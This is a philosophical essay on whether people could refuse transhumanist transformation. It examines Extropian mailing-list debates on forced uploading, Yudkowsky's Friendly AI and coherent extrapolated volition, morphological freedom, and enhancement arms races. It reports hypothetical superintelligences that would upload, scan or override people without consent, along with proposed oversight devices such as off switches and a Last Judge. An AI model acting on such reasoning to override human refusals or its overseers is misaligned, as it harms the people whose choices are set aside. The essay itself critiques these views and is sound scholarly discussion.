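Under this argument, a person's refusal to be uploaded or killed has no weight of its own. It is at most one more human opinion about what is good, and the fourth premise sets all such opinions aside. On 4 December, Yudkowsky accepted this consequence, saying he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew that its decision would result in humanity's death. He added that he had never proposed to exterminate anyone himself, and that such decisions should if possible belong only to superintelligence, since people had such a dismal record with them.

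Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, attacked the fourth premise the same day. He wrote that we may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but that probably everyone on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If we know even a few such things, the argument no longer shows that we should cause a singularity no matter what. He suggested that it might also be good that people now alive get the chance to survive it. He felt fairly sure that if postponing the singularity by one year would greatly improve everyone's chances, waiting would be right.

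Yudkowsky conceded that his argument would fail if the premise did, but denied that he *knew* torture to be wrong. He thought it at least 90 per cent likely to be "not right", and said he would cheerfully shoot such a torturer. He also wrote that "the ends cannot justify the means" for any being less than superintelligent. Two days later, after Bostrom had explained that knowledge need not mean complete certainty, Yudkowsky thought they were "basically in agreement".

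If so, that agreement defeats his argument, because the step from ignorance to superintelligence works only if human moral beliefs give no guidance at all. A belief held with 90 per cent confidence gives a good deal of guidance. Someone who thinks it very probably wrong to kill unwilling people has a strong reason to avoid a singularity that would kill them, or to delay it until it would not. Yudkowsky also argued, separately, against delay because humanity might destroy itself first. That is a serious consideration, but it rests on risk rather than on ignorance of morality, and it has to be weighed against the value of the people whom a rushed singularity might kill.

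He also answered that if it really is right that people survive, a superintelligence will see this and act on it, so its builders need not interfere. Bostrom replied that a very intelligent being might recognise what is good without caring about it, as some very intelligent and wicked humans do. He suggested building in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival.

On 6 December Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that a machine with a careless definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to upload and refuse even to relieve their boredom. This is a good warning about clumsy rules, and the AI in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* later did something similar to Caroline. But the example persuades only readers who already know that such a life would be terrible, and if the fourth premise is true, readers don't know that.

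Yudkowsky also denied that a gentler path would avoid coercion. Even if everyone's intelligence rose together, he wrote, "the Amish will go kicking and screaming". Yudkowsky, a singularitarian, thus accepted premise 2 of the consent objection, that the transformation would reach people who refused it. His argument is a weak answer to Bostrom, because coercion of a minority under one plan is no reason to prefer another plan that might kill everybody.

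Paul Hughes objected on his own behalf, writing on 3 December that nothing was more certain to him than his own awareness and that he would not give it up for an intelligence that was only arguably greater. He would take part in higher intelligence if he could keep control of his own decisions. Yudkowsky quoted him the next day as saying that he would no more die for a superior being's evolution than expect a child with an intellectual disability to die for his.

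On 6 December Hughes asked what Yudkowsky would do if the Borg from Star Trek arrived that day, with far better technology and further along towards their own singularity, which they called perfection. Hughes said he would resist them and hope to become something like an Organian, one of the godlike beings in the series, on his own terms. He argued that either path might have an infinite payoff, but the "Borg Path" required him to give up the awareness he was sure of, which he could keep on the "Organian Path".

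Part of this reasoning fails. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that being certain of something does not make it valuable: he was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, yet he preferred superintelligence. Comparing two infinite payoffs does not help much either. But Hughes was deciding about his own mind, so his refusal stands even if his reasons for it are poor.

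### Are refusers like patients who cannot decide?

By 2002 Yudkowsky was working on how to make a superintelligence benevolent. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used "Friendly", capitalized, as a technical term for such an AI. In April 2002, participants in the thread *Definitions of friendliness?* discussed an AI that would upload people without asking them. Lee Corbin saw no problem with this and hoped an AI would be that considerate, since "*Everyone* would be better off uploaded".

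Yudkowsky replied on 24 April that uploading people without their consent, as an alternative to exterminating them, would be "friendly, but not Friendly", meaning kinder than killing them but short of the standard he had in mind. He said the same of an AI that took 99 per cent of the universe for itself and helped humans on request in the remaining 1 per cent. These were his own views of what Friendliness contained, and he did not mean them to be final. He thought his job was to get the AI's structure right so that it could work out the content itself.

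Robert Bradbury objected that forced uploading would violate the sixth of the Extropian Principles, self-direction. More writes under that principle that Extropians decide for themselves "in what ways to change or to stay the same", which is close to what others call morphological freedom. They must also respect the self-direction of other people. More rejects coercion even for "the paternalistic protection of the individual". He argues that compulsion breeds ignorance and weakens the link between people's choices and what happens to them, which destroys personal responsibility.

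Bradbury was right about the text, which he knew well enough that More thanks him for comments on its drafts. But a statement of a group's beliefs can't settle a dispute with someone who rejects them, and More wrote that the principles are not rules to impose on anyone. Corbin could have dropped the sixth principle. Bradbury also gave a personal reason, which was that he already found life meaningless and expected to find it more so inside an AI. Having got out of one womb, he said, he was not going to climb back into another without a lot of thought.

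Samantha Atkins answered him on 25 April with the case of a madman who will destroy himself and others unless he is treated, but who is too mad to agree to treatment. Anyone who meets him must treat him, restrain him, kill him or let him go on. She suggested that a compassionate superintelligence might see humanity in much the same way. Many people might be too mad to accept a cure, because it would change them more than they could bear, and might be about to destroy one another and their saner neighbours.

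Atkins's madman is both mad and dangerous, and these are separate reasons for stopping him. If he is about to kill people, others may restrain him even if he is sane, much as the Ontario judges left room for public health measures. But this second reason applies only to people who threaten others, and an Amish farmer who declines to be uploaded threatens nobody. Even when someone is dangerous, the need to restrain him does not by itself permit anyone to rebuild his mind.

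Anyone who wanted to treat the farmer as a patient would have to show that he could not make the decision, for instance by the British test of capacity. His capacity would be in doubt if, after a careful explanation, he could not say what the scanner does to a brain, forgot the answer before deciding, or believed that the staff were impostors sent by an enemy. An examiner could discover any of these without knowing whether he had said yes or no.

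Disagreement is not evidence of this kind. Someone may understand the procedure and refuse because they expect it to kill them. People who accept uploading think this is a mistake, but people who reject it could equally conclude that the volunteers are suicidal. If each side may treat the other's answer as a symptom of mental illness, whoever controls the machines will decide who is sane.

Den Otter had made this same argument in February 1998, holding that freedom of choice does not apply to the mentally ill and that unbearable suffering is the only rational reason to want to die. Anyone else who refused rescue would then count as mentally ill for refusing it. Forste had already answered this argument in the first thread by pointing out that a wish to die does not, on its own, show that a person is insane.

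A person has the capacity to make a decision if they understand it well enough, even if someone else understands it far better. Surgeons usually understand an operation far better than their patients do, and this does not make the patients incompetent. A defender of Atkins could say that the test has to change for uploading, because every human being might be like a toddler beside a superintelligence, unable to grasp what uploading involves. But if uploading really were beyond all human understanding, the AI would have to turn away the volunteers before it could think of overruling anyone who had refused.

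Atkins expected the AI to do something milder than the comparison suggests. She thought it might keep constantly updated scans of everyone and use them to bring people back in different circumstances after a calamity. This is close to Allsop's paramedics for people who have said nothing about being copied, but the scan itself would override the wishes of anyone who had refused.

On 28 April Corbin agreed with Atkins and called it "no less than criminal" not to keep such scans. Corbin asked whether those who disagreed would leave people to die on a raft at sea, or fail to resurrect prehistoric humans if that became possible. Neither example involves a refusal, since castaways normally want to be rescued and nobody asked prehistoric people about resurrection. Corbin did not discuss the closest case to forced uploading, a castaway who understands the danger and refuses rescue.

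### How far these writers dismissed consent

Some of them clearly did. Den Otter said so outright, and Corbin came close. Eugene Leitl gave the most detailed plan for forced uploading. In September 2000 he was asked what would be wrong with letting the Amish go extinct. He answered that nothing would be wrong in principle, but that as a human being he would object. He would offer the Amish a choice, upload by force those who rejected it, and erase their memory of what had just happened. They could then carry on as before, inside a computer without knowing it, for as long as he could spare the resources.

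Leitl admitted that this was becoming "ethically iffy". The choice he offered was empty because both answers led to an upload. It resembled the humanoids' invitation to Underhill to sign when he was ready. Erasing the memory would spare people distress, but it would also prevent them from ever approving of what he had done or complaining about it.

Others defended consent. Butler and Forste argued for a person's right to refuse rescue altogether, Finney would probably have done no more than try to persuade an adult, and Allsop's paramedics would have accepted a specific refusal. The rule against paternalistic coercion was older than these threads, since More had put the same sentence in the 1995 version of the principles. A critic who quotes den Otter as the voice of the movement has to explain why, in the post of 7 August 1997, den Otter attacked the Extropians for treating free choice as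 sacred.

The rest are harder to place because they changed or qualified their views. In June 2001 Atkins quoted Bradbury as calling it "moderately to extremely unextropian" to try to preserve oneself when faced with a transcendent AI. Less than a year later, Bradbury appealed to self-direction. Yudkowsky moved in the same direction. In 1998 he would have accepted humanity's extermination if a superintelligence judged it right. By May 2001 he was writing, in a passage that Bradbury quoted and disputed, that replacing everyone on Earth with other people would violate the rights of six billion individuals. This handful of emails shows that the list had no common position on forcing people and that its members noticed the problem without help from critics, though it cannot show what most subscribers believed.

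Changes to the shared world were harder to deal with. In June 2002 Leitl and Yudkowsky argued about the "Sysop Scenario", in which an AI controls the hardware on which everyone lives and blocks harmful acts, such as shooting someone without their consent. Leitl, who had been willing to upload the Amish by force, now called absolute control and enforcement "intrinsically evil". Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between blocking a gunshot and threatening the gunman with prison, except that blocking it would work better and cause less fear. But he said that reaching into people's minds to change their plans would be "entirely evil".

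This protects the individual mind much better than Yudkowsky's posts of 1997 and 1998 did. Leitl still questioned who had the right to begin. He did not trust any human to build such an AI. When Yudkowsky said that human-level minds should not choose a future under a single ruling AI, Leitl answered that building an entity to make that choice was itself a choice. Yudkowsky replied that the builders would have no privileged influence over the AI. That might make it impartial, but a small group would still have started it without asking anyone else. Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the AI be guided by what humanity would agree on wanting if it were wiser and better informed.

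## The right to refuse enhancement and whether it would survive competition

Bradbury had answered the idea of forced uploading by appealing to self-direction, but that principle did not specify what people who refuse to change may demand of others. Sandberg addressed this in a June 2001 talk at a transhumanist conference in Berlin, which became the basis of *Morphological Freedom*. He describes morphological freedom as a negative right, which obliges others to leave its holder alone but not to help. If he wants green skin, others may not stop him, but they don't have to pay for it. The same right forbids anyone to change him against his wishes, and he holds that no social circumstances ever justify overruling it.

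On this account, the reply that nobody will be forced rests on a right rather than on enthusiasts' good behavior. Sandberg also gives a political reason to expect the right to last. Laws that only forbid coercion are supported out of fear, which fades as a technology becomes familiar. A right to change or not to change would also attract people who want to use the technology, giving those who refuse more allies.

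Sandberg recognises that people can be pressured without being forced. In his example, a health official wants to save money by curing disabled people, some of whom have built their lives and identities around a disability. A ban on compulsory treatment would stop the official from operating on them, but not from denouncing them as irresponsible and a waste of public money. Sandberg therefore also wants legal protection against discrimination.

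The Transhumanist Declaration, the movement's common statement, includes the same right. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprints a version whose eighth article covers the right "to use or not to use" life extension, cryonics, uploading and other techniques. Den Otter and Leitl both helped write the original 1998 text. Den Otter had wanted to freeze unwilling relatives, and in 2000 Leitl described uploading the Amish by force. Various people have changed the wording since 1998, and there is little record of who changed what, so it is unclear whether either man ever endorsed a right not to use these technologies.

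The right also has limits. Sandberg's talk deals only with informed, consenting adults, and excludes future people and any deliberate change to the brain's motivational systems. The second exclusion is large because many of the most radical changes would alter what people want. Some thinkers also believe that humanity has a duty to become posthuman. In the later essay *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg points out that such a duty conflicts with an open right to refuse, since anyone who hesitates would be failing the species.

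### Leaving the refusers behind

Some enthusiasts propose to protect people who refuse enhancement by living apart from them. A commenter on a blog run by The New Atlantis imagined transhumanists uploading themselves into computers underground or in space while everyone else carried on in the physical world, so that "everyone gets what they want". A comment on another post there predicted a world of transhumanist and traditional city-states that trade with one another and let people move between them, with the most radical groups going into space. According to Next Nature, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks people who want advanced enhancement will settle on Mars or aboard space vessels because laws on Earth will probably stay too strict to allow it.

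If the enthusiasts really left, premise 2 of the consent objection would be false, because the transformation would not reach the people who refused it. This version of the first reply does the most for them, but leaving would not be enough. A computer buried underground would still draw on the same planet's energy and materials. The people who stayed would also depend on the goodwill of neighbours who might become far more powerful than they are, and whose goals might drift, as Sandberg expected of group minds. A promise the enthusiasts made when they left would be hard to enforce a century later.

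Free movement between city-states helps adults who dislike the one they live in. It does less for a traditional state whose young people keep leaving, although the state has no right to make them stay. A harder problem is that most available enhancements would not require anyone to move. Someone who takes a drug to concentrate better will probably want to keep working in the same office.

### How free choices can leave both people worse off

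Suppose that Anna and Ben are equally good candidates for a job that each values at 10 points. A memory implant would guarantee the job to either of them if the other lacked it. Getting the implant means a loss of 3 points in money, risk and recovery time, and it has no other benefit. If both have it, their chances are equal again. The table shows the average result for each person, based on these invented figures.

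| | Ben declines | Ben has the implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna declines** | Anna 5, Ben 5 | Anna 0, Ben 7 |
| **Anna has the implant** | Anna 7, Ben 0 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |

Anna does better with the implant whatever Ben does. If he declines it, she gets 7 points instead of 5, and if he gets it, she gets 2 instead of 0. Ben faces the same choice, so both get the implant and end up with 2 points each, although they would have had 5 each if both had declined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

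Anna and Ben both gave valid consent to surgery. They are competent, they know the figures, and nobody threatened them. But each agreed only to their own implant, not to the other's. Neither agreed to turn a contest between people without implants into one between people with them. Neither could have prevented this alone, because declining while the other went ahead would have meant getting nothing.

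Anna still has her morphological freedom, since no surgeon may touch her without her consent. Refusing would protect her body but not her prospects of working as she did before, and people have a weaker claim to such prospects than to their own bodies. Her position resembles that of Underhill in *With Folded Hands*, who remained free not to sign while his business failed. However, the humanoids set out to remove Underhill's alternatives, while Ben only exercised the same right that Anna has.

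The same result follows whenever the implant, apart from the job, leaves its user worse off by less than half the job's value. If a better memory were worth more than 3 points to each of them for its own sake, both would gain from the implant, and the trap would disappear. But someone who refused on principle would still lose the job, so showing that an enhancement is good for its users does not answer the refuser's complaint.

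In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg expects technology to become rapidly cheaper relative to wages and to spread in much less than a human generation. He also thinks that a society that values diversity will always have people who refrain, and will respect them. Falling prices answer the worry that only the rich will be able to afford enhancement, but they make matters worse for people who don't want it at any price, because more of their rivals will have it. Respect may be enough for a potter whose customers like handmade bowls, but an employer who compares candidates' test results can respect one candidate's decision to refrain and still hire an enhanced candidate who scored higher.

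### Enhancements that go out of date

Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, argues that people who gain an advantage from enhancement might not keep it for long. He supposes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best available version looks clumsy after five years and embarrassingly out of date after ten. People could replace some enhancements, such as a drug or a powered exoskeleton, but others might be impossible to update. Parents can edit an embryo's genes only once. A brain implant may work only if a child receives it while the brain is still adaptable, as with cochlear implants for children born deaf. Surgery may also scar the tissue that a later device would need.

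The result would be what Sparrow calls an "enhanced rat race". People now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at their peak relative to others. In Sparrow's scenario, that period shrinks to two or three years in their early twenties, followed by decades of competing against younger people with better enhancements. Some would be worse off than if they had never been enhanced. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. The implant then stops working because its manufacturer has closed.

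This extends the trap to enhancements that are good in themselves. A longer life or a better memory is worth having even if everybody else has one too, but a person who chooses it for that reason will still have to compete with people who received a better version later. Sparrow concludes that it may be rational to accept such an enhancement when it is available and also rational to prefer that nobody could have it. A pact like the one Anna and Ben might have made is impossible here because the future rivals have not been born.

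Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, applies the argument to gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have better genes than those conceived in 2030, and those conceived in 2040 better genes still. He adds that once even a small number of people begin, the genes of unenhanced people become obsolete too. This would happen to them without their agreeing to anything, or even making a choice under pressure.

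One might answer that markets make people's skills obsolete all the time. Motor cars ruined blacksmiths, and hardly anyone thinks the blacksmiths were entitled to a veto. Sparrow responds that skills differ from genes, since people can retrain, and losing one skill leaves their other abilities as current as anybody's. This difference of degree makes the genetic loss more serious, but it does not make competition equivalent to operating on someone without consent.

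The argument also depends heavily on the pace of progress. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls rapid improvement an empirical speculation and notes that some writers dispute it. Sparrow also doubts it. He borrows the premise from enthusiasts, who need rapid progress if gene editing is to enhance anyone in the next few decades, and he accepts that slow progress would produce differences much like those that already exist between generations. His case is therefore strongest against embryo modification if the technology improves quickly and nobody can later undo the changes, and it gives little reason to object to a pill.

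### Whether an enhanced majority could overrule everyone else

People who refuse enhancement may lose jobs and income to competition, but they would presumably keep the legal power to run their own lives. The philosopher Daniel Wikler questioned this in a 2009 essay on paternalism and cognitive enhancement. Societies let most adults make their own decisions but restrict some people with serious intellectual disabilities for their own protection. If a large gap in ability justifies those restrictions, Wikler asked, could an enhanced majority justly restrict unenhanced people in the same way?

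Wikler's objection is that the standard for understanding a decision well enough depends partly on how hard decisions are, which the majority largely determines. This complicates the reply already given to Atkins's comparison of humanity with a madman, that people need only meet that standard. People with much better memories and powers of calculation might come to write pension contracts that no unenhanced person could follow. An unenhanced adult might then fail an honest test of capacity to sign one, even though their abilities had not changed.

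The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies to the broader fear that enhanced people would count for more than others. He argues that equal moral status depends on passing a threshold, roughly the ability to act on moral reasons and answer to others for what one does. Everyone above it has the same status, just as someone who is unusually good at moral reasoning today has no greater right to life than anyone else. Enhancement would put some people much further above the threshold without lowering the status of others already above it.

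Buchanan's view of moral status seems right, but it answers only part of Wikler's challenge. Patients with dementia may have full moral status while somebody else manages their money. An enhanced majority could accept Buchanan's view and still appoint guardians for the unenhanced.

Two features of existing law would limit how far an enhanced majority could go in treating unenhanced people as unable to decide. Capacity is judged separately for each decision, so a man who cannot follow an enhanced pension contract may still understand that he does not want a machine to scan his brain. And under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed. A majority that had made contracts harder could hardly claim to have taken those steps if it refused to offer a simpler one. But these rules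 would protect unenhanced people only while the majority chose to keep them, and Sparrow thinks obsolescence might weaken people's belief in equality.

The majority could also exclude people without declaring them incompetent. Drawing on Buchanan, Sparrow gives the example of a bridge game, which the other players cannot enjoy if a small child is playing. They have a legitimate interest in playing without the child, and can have it without thinking that the child matters less. Enhanced people might have the same kind of interest in working, trading or governing only with each other. People who refused enhancement would probably be more likely to be excluded in this way than to be placed under compulsory guardianship, and a right not to be changed would not protect them from it.

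### Children who never agreed

Sandberg set aside people who do not yet exist, including everyone whose genes somebody else might design. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made them the centre of his case against genetic enhancement. As Sparrow summarises it, Habermas thinks enhancement would blur the distinction between what is born and what is made, and that people cannot fully regard themselves as free and equal if their genes reflect a third party's decisions. A teenager can argue with her parents about how they brought her up, and perhaps shake off its effects, but she cannot do this with a plan they wrote into her genes.

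Parents also cannot be sure that their child will welcome the traits they choose. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, reports Habermas's point that an excellent memory could be a curse to a person with things to forget. Habermas also argues, as quoted in *Modifying the environment or human nature?*, that a pluralist democracy cannot approve genetic improvements, because it protects every citizen's equal right to lead his or her own life, and choosing a child's traits favours some ways of living over others in advance.

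Gunderson replies that consent is the wrong concept here. Someone who does not exist can neither give nor withhold consent, so it makes no sense to condemn an act because that person has not consented. The right not to be treated without consent belongs to people who are in some sense able to give it. If a lack of consent were enough to make a genetic change wrong, it would also be wrong to prevent Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited condition that usually kills in early childhood. Gunderson also cites the bioethicist Søren Holm, who points out that people commonly choose which country to live in without their descendants' agreement.

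Habermas would allow changes that prevent an evil so extreme that anybody could be expected to want to avoid it, so the example of Tay-Sachs does not count against him. Gunderson's main point still holds. An embryo has not refused anything, and an unedited child has not agreed to its genes either, so the lack of consent cannot show whether parents should have an edited or an unedited child.

Gunderson proposes replacing consent with moral autonomy, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A genetic change that helped a person control violent urges would pass this test, and one that deadened empathy would fail. The test is useful but rather narrow. Parents who designed a daughter to be a concert pianist might leave her moral abilities untouched, but she could still complain that they had shaped her irreversibly to suit their own ambition, when she had more right to decide this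 than they did. That complaint makes sense even though she could not have been asked.

Competition also makes the parents' position harder. A couple who would rather leave their child's genes alone must make Anna's choice for the child, who bears the result either way. On Sparrow's account, they could always give the child better genes by waiting another year, but if they kept waiting, it would eventually be too late to have one.

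### Bans, and changing the terms of the choice

If people cannot avoid the race individually, they might avoid it through law. In 2002 the American lawyer George Annas and two colleagues proposed an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They argued that altering the species concerns everybody, so no scientist or company has the authority to do it alone. They also feared that enhanced and ordinary humans might eventually try to exterminate each other. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, warned in 2004 that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism, because equal rights rest on a belief that people share a human essence that matters more than their differences. He also asked whether anybody could hold back once some people had moved ahead, which is Anna's problem extended to a whole society. Fukuyama wants regulators who can tell therapy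 from enhancement and restrict enhancement.

Hibbard (2006), in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, wrote that if some people became radically more intelligent and kept their competitive instincts, they could create a society that the vast majority would not want. But he thought it would be shameful, and politically impossible, to ban technologies that could greatly improve everyone's life.

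Transhumanists reply that a ban would itself impose one group's preferences on another. In *The Case for Enhancing People*, published in The New Atlantis, Ronald Bailey argues that people who do not want enhancement should let others go ahead, and that existing political institutions can keep the peace between the two groups. *Morphological Freedom* argues that any society-wide policy forces some citizens to act against their beliefs and spreads policymakers' mistakes to everybody, whereas an individual's mistakes mainly affect that individual.

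The charge has some force. A person who could have lived another 50 healthy years and dies because of a ban has lost a great deal to other people's ideas about human nature. But a ban differs from a forced operation. Medical law gave Georgette Malette the power to forbid a transfusion, but it doesn't give patients a similar power to demand whatever treatment they want. Sandberg's claim that mistakes affect only the person who makes them also fails in competitive cases, where Anna loses the job because of Ben's choice.

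Whether a rule imposes anything on people depends on what they want. Anna and Ben would both vote to prohibit the implant, since each would then have 5 points instead of 2, so the rule would serve their existing preferences. A third candidate who wanted a better memory for its own sake would vote against the rule and lose something real if it passed. This favours a narrow rule over a general one. Sparrow suggests prohibiting enhancements that people cannot update, and he does not expect his argument to work for every kind of enhancement. A treaty like the one Annas proposed would cover far more, and how a population could fairly agree to it is a separate problem.

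Another approach is to keep the technology legal but change what happens to people who decline it. In *The Politics of Morphological Freedom*, Carrico (2006) supports morphological freedom but argues that current versions of it are biased towards modification and treat any market bargain as consensual. Carrico calls consent "vacuous" when it results from misinformation, unfairness or the threat of force. Carrico thinks real consent must be informed and free of duress, which requires that everyone have trustworthy information, healthcare and a guaranteed basic income.

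An income could help, as the implant example shows. Suppose the candidate who misses the job receives support worth 5 points. If neither candidate has the implant, each can now expect 7.5, while Anna would get only 7 if she alone had it. If Ben has it, she gets 5 by declining and 4.5 by following him. Declining is now better for her whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. With these figures, any support worth more than 4 points would be enough, leaving aside who pays for it.

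Sandberg answers that Carrico's demands belong largely to the old debate between liberals and social democrats about sharing resources, and reveal little disagreement about what morphological freedom is. That is fair as a point about definitions, but the support Carrico demands decides whether Anna can afford to use her right, so it bears on the claim that people will be free to refuse these technologies. Support would do less for goods that only a few people can hold at once, such as seats in parliament. A candidate without an implant might have a comfortable income and still lose every election to people who had one.

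## Coherent extrapolated volition: acting on what wiser people would want

A rule that stopped Anna and Ben from competing over implants would bind everyone, so someone would have to choose it. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would have a superintelligence make such choices by working out what a wiser humanity would decide. CEV is probably the most carefully worked-out version of the reply that a wiser person would agree.

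Yudkowsky wanted to avoid the futures in *With Folded Hands* and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. He thought most people careless enough to build an AI around a few moral principles would get everyone killed. If they somehow got the engineering right, the result might resemble Williamson's humanoids. Any short list would leave out most of what people value, and he thought programmers had no special right to choose the principles. He wanted the AI to find its goals in human minds instead.

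### Fred and the two boxes

The paper's main example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense his "volition". A friend who knows where the diamond is and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without really helping him.

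Yudkowsky states the problem in four ways. The first is about Fred's welfare, since he would be happier with box B. The second is about later approval, since he will wish he had chosen B if he gets A. The third is about his present aim, since he has wanted the diamond all along and A doesn't contain it. The fourth is about hypothetical consent, since he would have chosen B if he had known the facts.

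All four favour box B in Fred's case, but they may not all favour uploading. Suppose a woman refuses to be uploaded because she wants to go on living and thinks the scanner would kill her and make a copy. The upload might be happy and glad of the procedure. But if she was right that it is only a copy, her aim has failed completely and the approval comes from somebody else.

The friend can tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand over box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Telling Fred leaves the decision with him, and moving the diamond gives him both what he asked for and what he wanted. So a gap between someone's decision and their volition doesn't by itself justify overriding the decision. A superintelligence should often be able to help without doing so.

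### What "wiser" means

CEV extends this idea from one man's guess to everything humanity might want. Yudkowsky asks what people would wish for under four conditions.

- **If they knew more.** Fred asks for box B once he knows where the diamond is.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but another week's thought would reveal a simpler way. Yudkowsky includes thinking more cleverly under this heading.
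- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
- **If they had grown up farther together.** People change their minds by talking to one another, so the AI should not predict what each would become "alone in a padded cell".

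Only the first condition is limited to correcting mistakes of fact, which even weak paternalists accept as a reason to intervene. The third changes what Fred wants, though by a standard he already holds. It would change little in a devout man who refuses uploading and has no wish to become less devout, although the other three might still change his mind.

The AI would predict these changes without making them in anyone, then look for wishes that different people's wiser selves share, which is what "coherent" refers to. Where the predictions lead to several different outcomes, Yudkowsky wrote, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later account on the AI reference site Arbital, explains that nearly everyone would agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but they would disagree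 about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second.

In a mailing-list post of 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky added that the AI should work out what wiser people would *decide*, and not just what they would want. His technical reason was that people make decisions but do not have one consistent set of goals that a programmer could copy into a machine. The change also brings CEV a little closer to consent, since a person can want a cigarette and decide against it. But nobody has made the decision that the AI would act on, and philosophers have doubted that a hypothetical decision can substitute for a real one.

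Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction of what someone would want. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject the banana if offered it and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained; at a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious; and at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

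When a person refuses something, it matters a great deal how far her extrapolated wishes are from her present ones. If a woman would agree to uploading after a ten-minute explanation, the AI can explain and ask again. It would need to override her refusal only at medium or long distance, where she could not recognise the supposed wish as her own.

### What protects someone who refuses

Yudkowsky strongly opposes people overriding one another's refusals. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". People are bad at predicting one another's wishes and too ready to interfere for others' own good, so a friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily accept. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He mentions parents and children as a recognised but dangerous exception.

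Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a superintelligence. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he writes. He had drawn a similar distinction between humans and Powers in 1997. His example is a genie that tries to warn Fred about a dangerous wish but grants it anyway after Fred angrily orders it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him.

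That seems right, but it does little to justify forced uploading. Fred has refused to listen, whereas the person whose disagreement settles the matter has heard the argument. A genie that refuses a dangerous wish also leaves Fred as he was, while uploading him against his will would do something to him that he never wished for.

As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and should be "conservative about saying 'yes'". Suppose there were an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we could not understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Uploading everyone would bring about a very specific change, so under this rule it would need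 wide agreement among volitions that were not too distant.

However, the "no" that counts for more comes from people's wiser selves, who can object to their present choices. Suppose a dying old man refuses uploading. "Do not let him die" is also a warning against something irreversible, and the computer in *Prime Intellect* could have given it as a reason for restoring Caroline. The rule protects people like him only if the AI tries to prevent the upload rather than the death.

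If the predictions became too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. The programmers might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky allows the programmers to stop the project but not to adjust its results: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." In Arbital's version, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the future that could tempt them to interfere.

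A Last Judge could save people from a terrible mistake, but could do little to help a small minority. The judge can only answer yes or no to the whole outcome, and so cannot approve it on the condition that the Amish are left alone. The judge would have to give up a future that might be wonderful for billions of people to spare the few who refused it.

Yudkowsky then weakened some of these protections. While finishing the paper, he decided that he had been confusing two versions of CEV. The first, a "Nice Place to Live", described how people might be governed for a while. The second was a starting procedure that would first determine what procedure humanity wants, then perhaps replace itself entirely. He moved his rules about coherence and influence, including the one that makes "no" easier than "yes", into the first category. They might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if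 they did not make the procedure too hard to replace.

He worried that people who have to compromise on everything can never get rid of the rule requiring compromise, so he thought a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the whole procedure. This makes sense if the programmers' first attempt is likely to be flawed. But it also means that a large majority might start by dropping the rule most useful to people who refuse.

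### Whether the past should have a veto

If programmers check the outcome before letting the AI proceed, a safeguard Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge, they may reject a good future because it shocks them. "But should the past have a veto over the future?" he asks. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing their country in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

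He thinks our own future is certain to horrify us, however good it is. The shocks he says it might contain include the end of private property, the legalisation of rape, and the possibility that "everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not." He uses these examples to show how hard it would be for a Last Judge to tell a disaster from progress, not to predict or recommend them.

The argument shows that disgust at a future is weak evidence against it, but it gives much less support to ignoring people's refusals. The American of 1800 who objects to an interracial marriage objects to what two other people do with their own lives, whereas a person who refuses uploading objects to what others would do to them. The historical example even supports respecting refusals, because slaveholders overrode the refusals of the people they enslaved, and abolition was progress largely because it stopped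 them. Compulsory uploading would take away a power to refuse that people now have.

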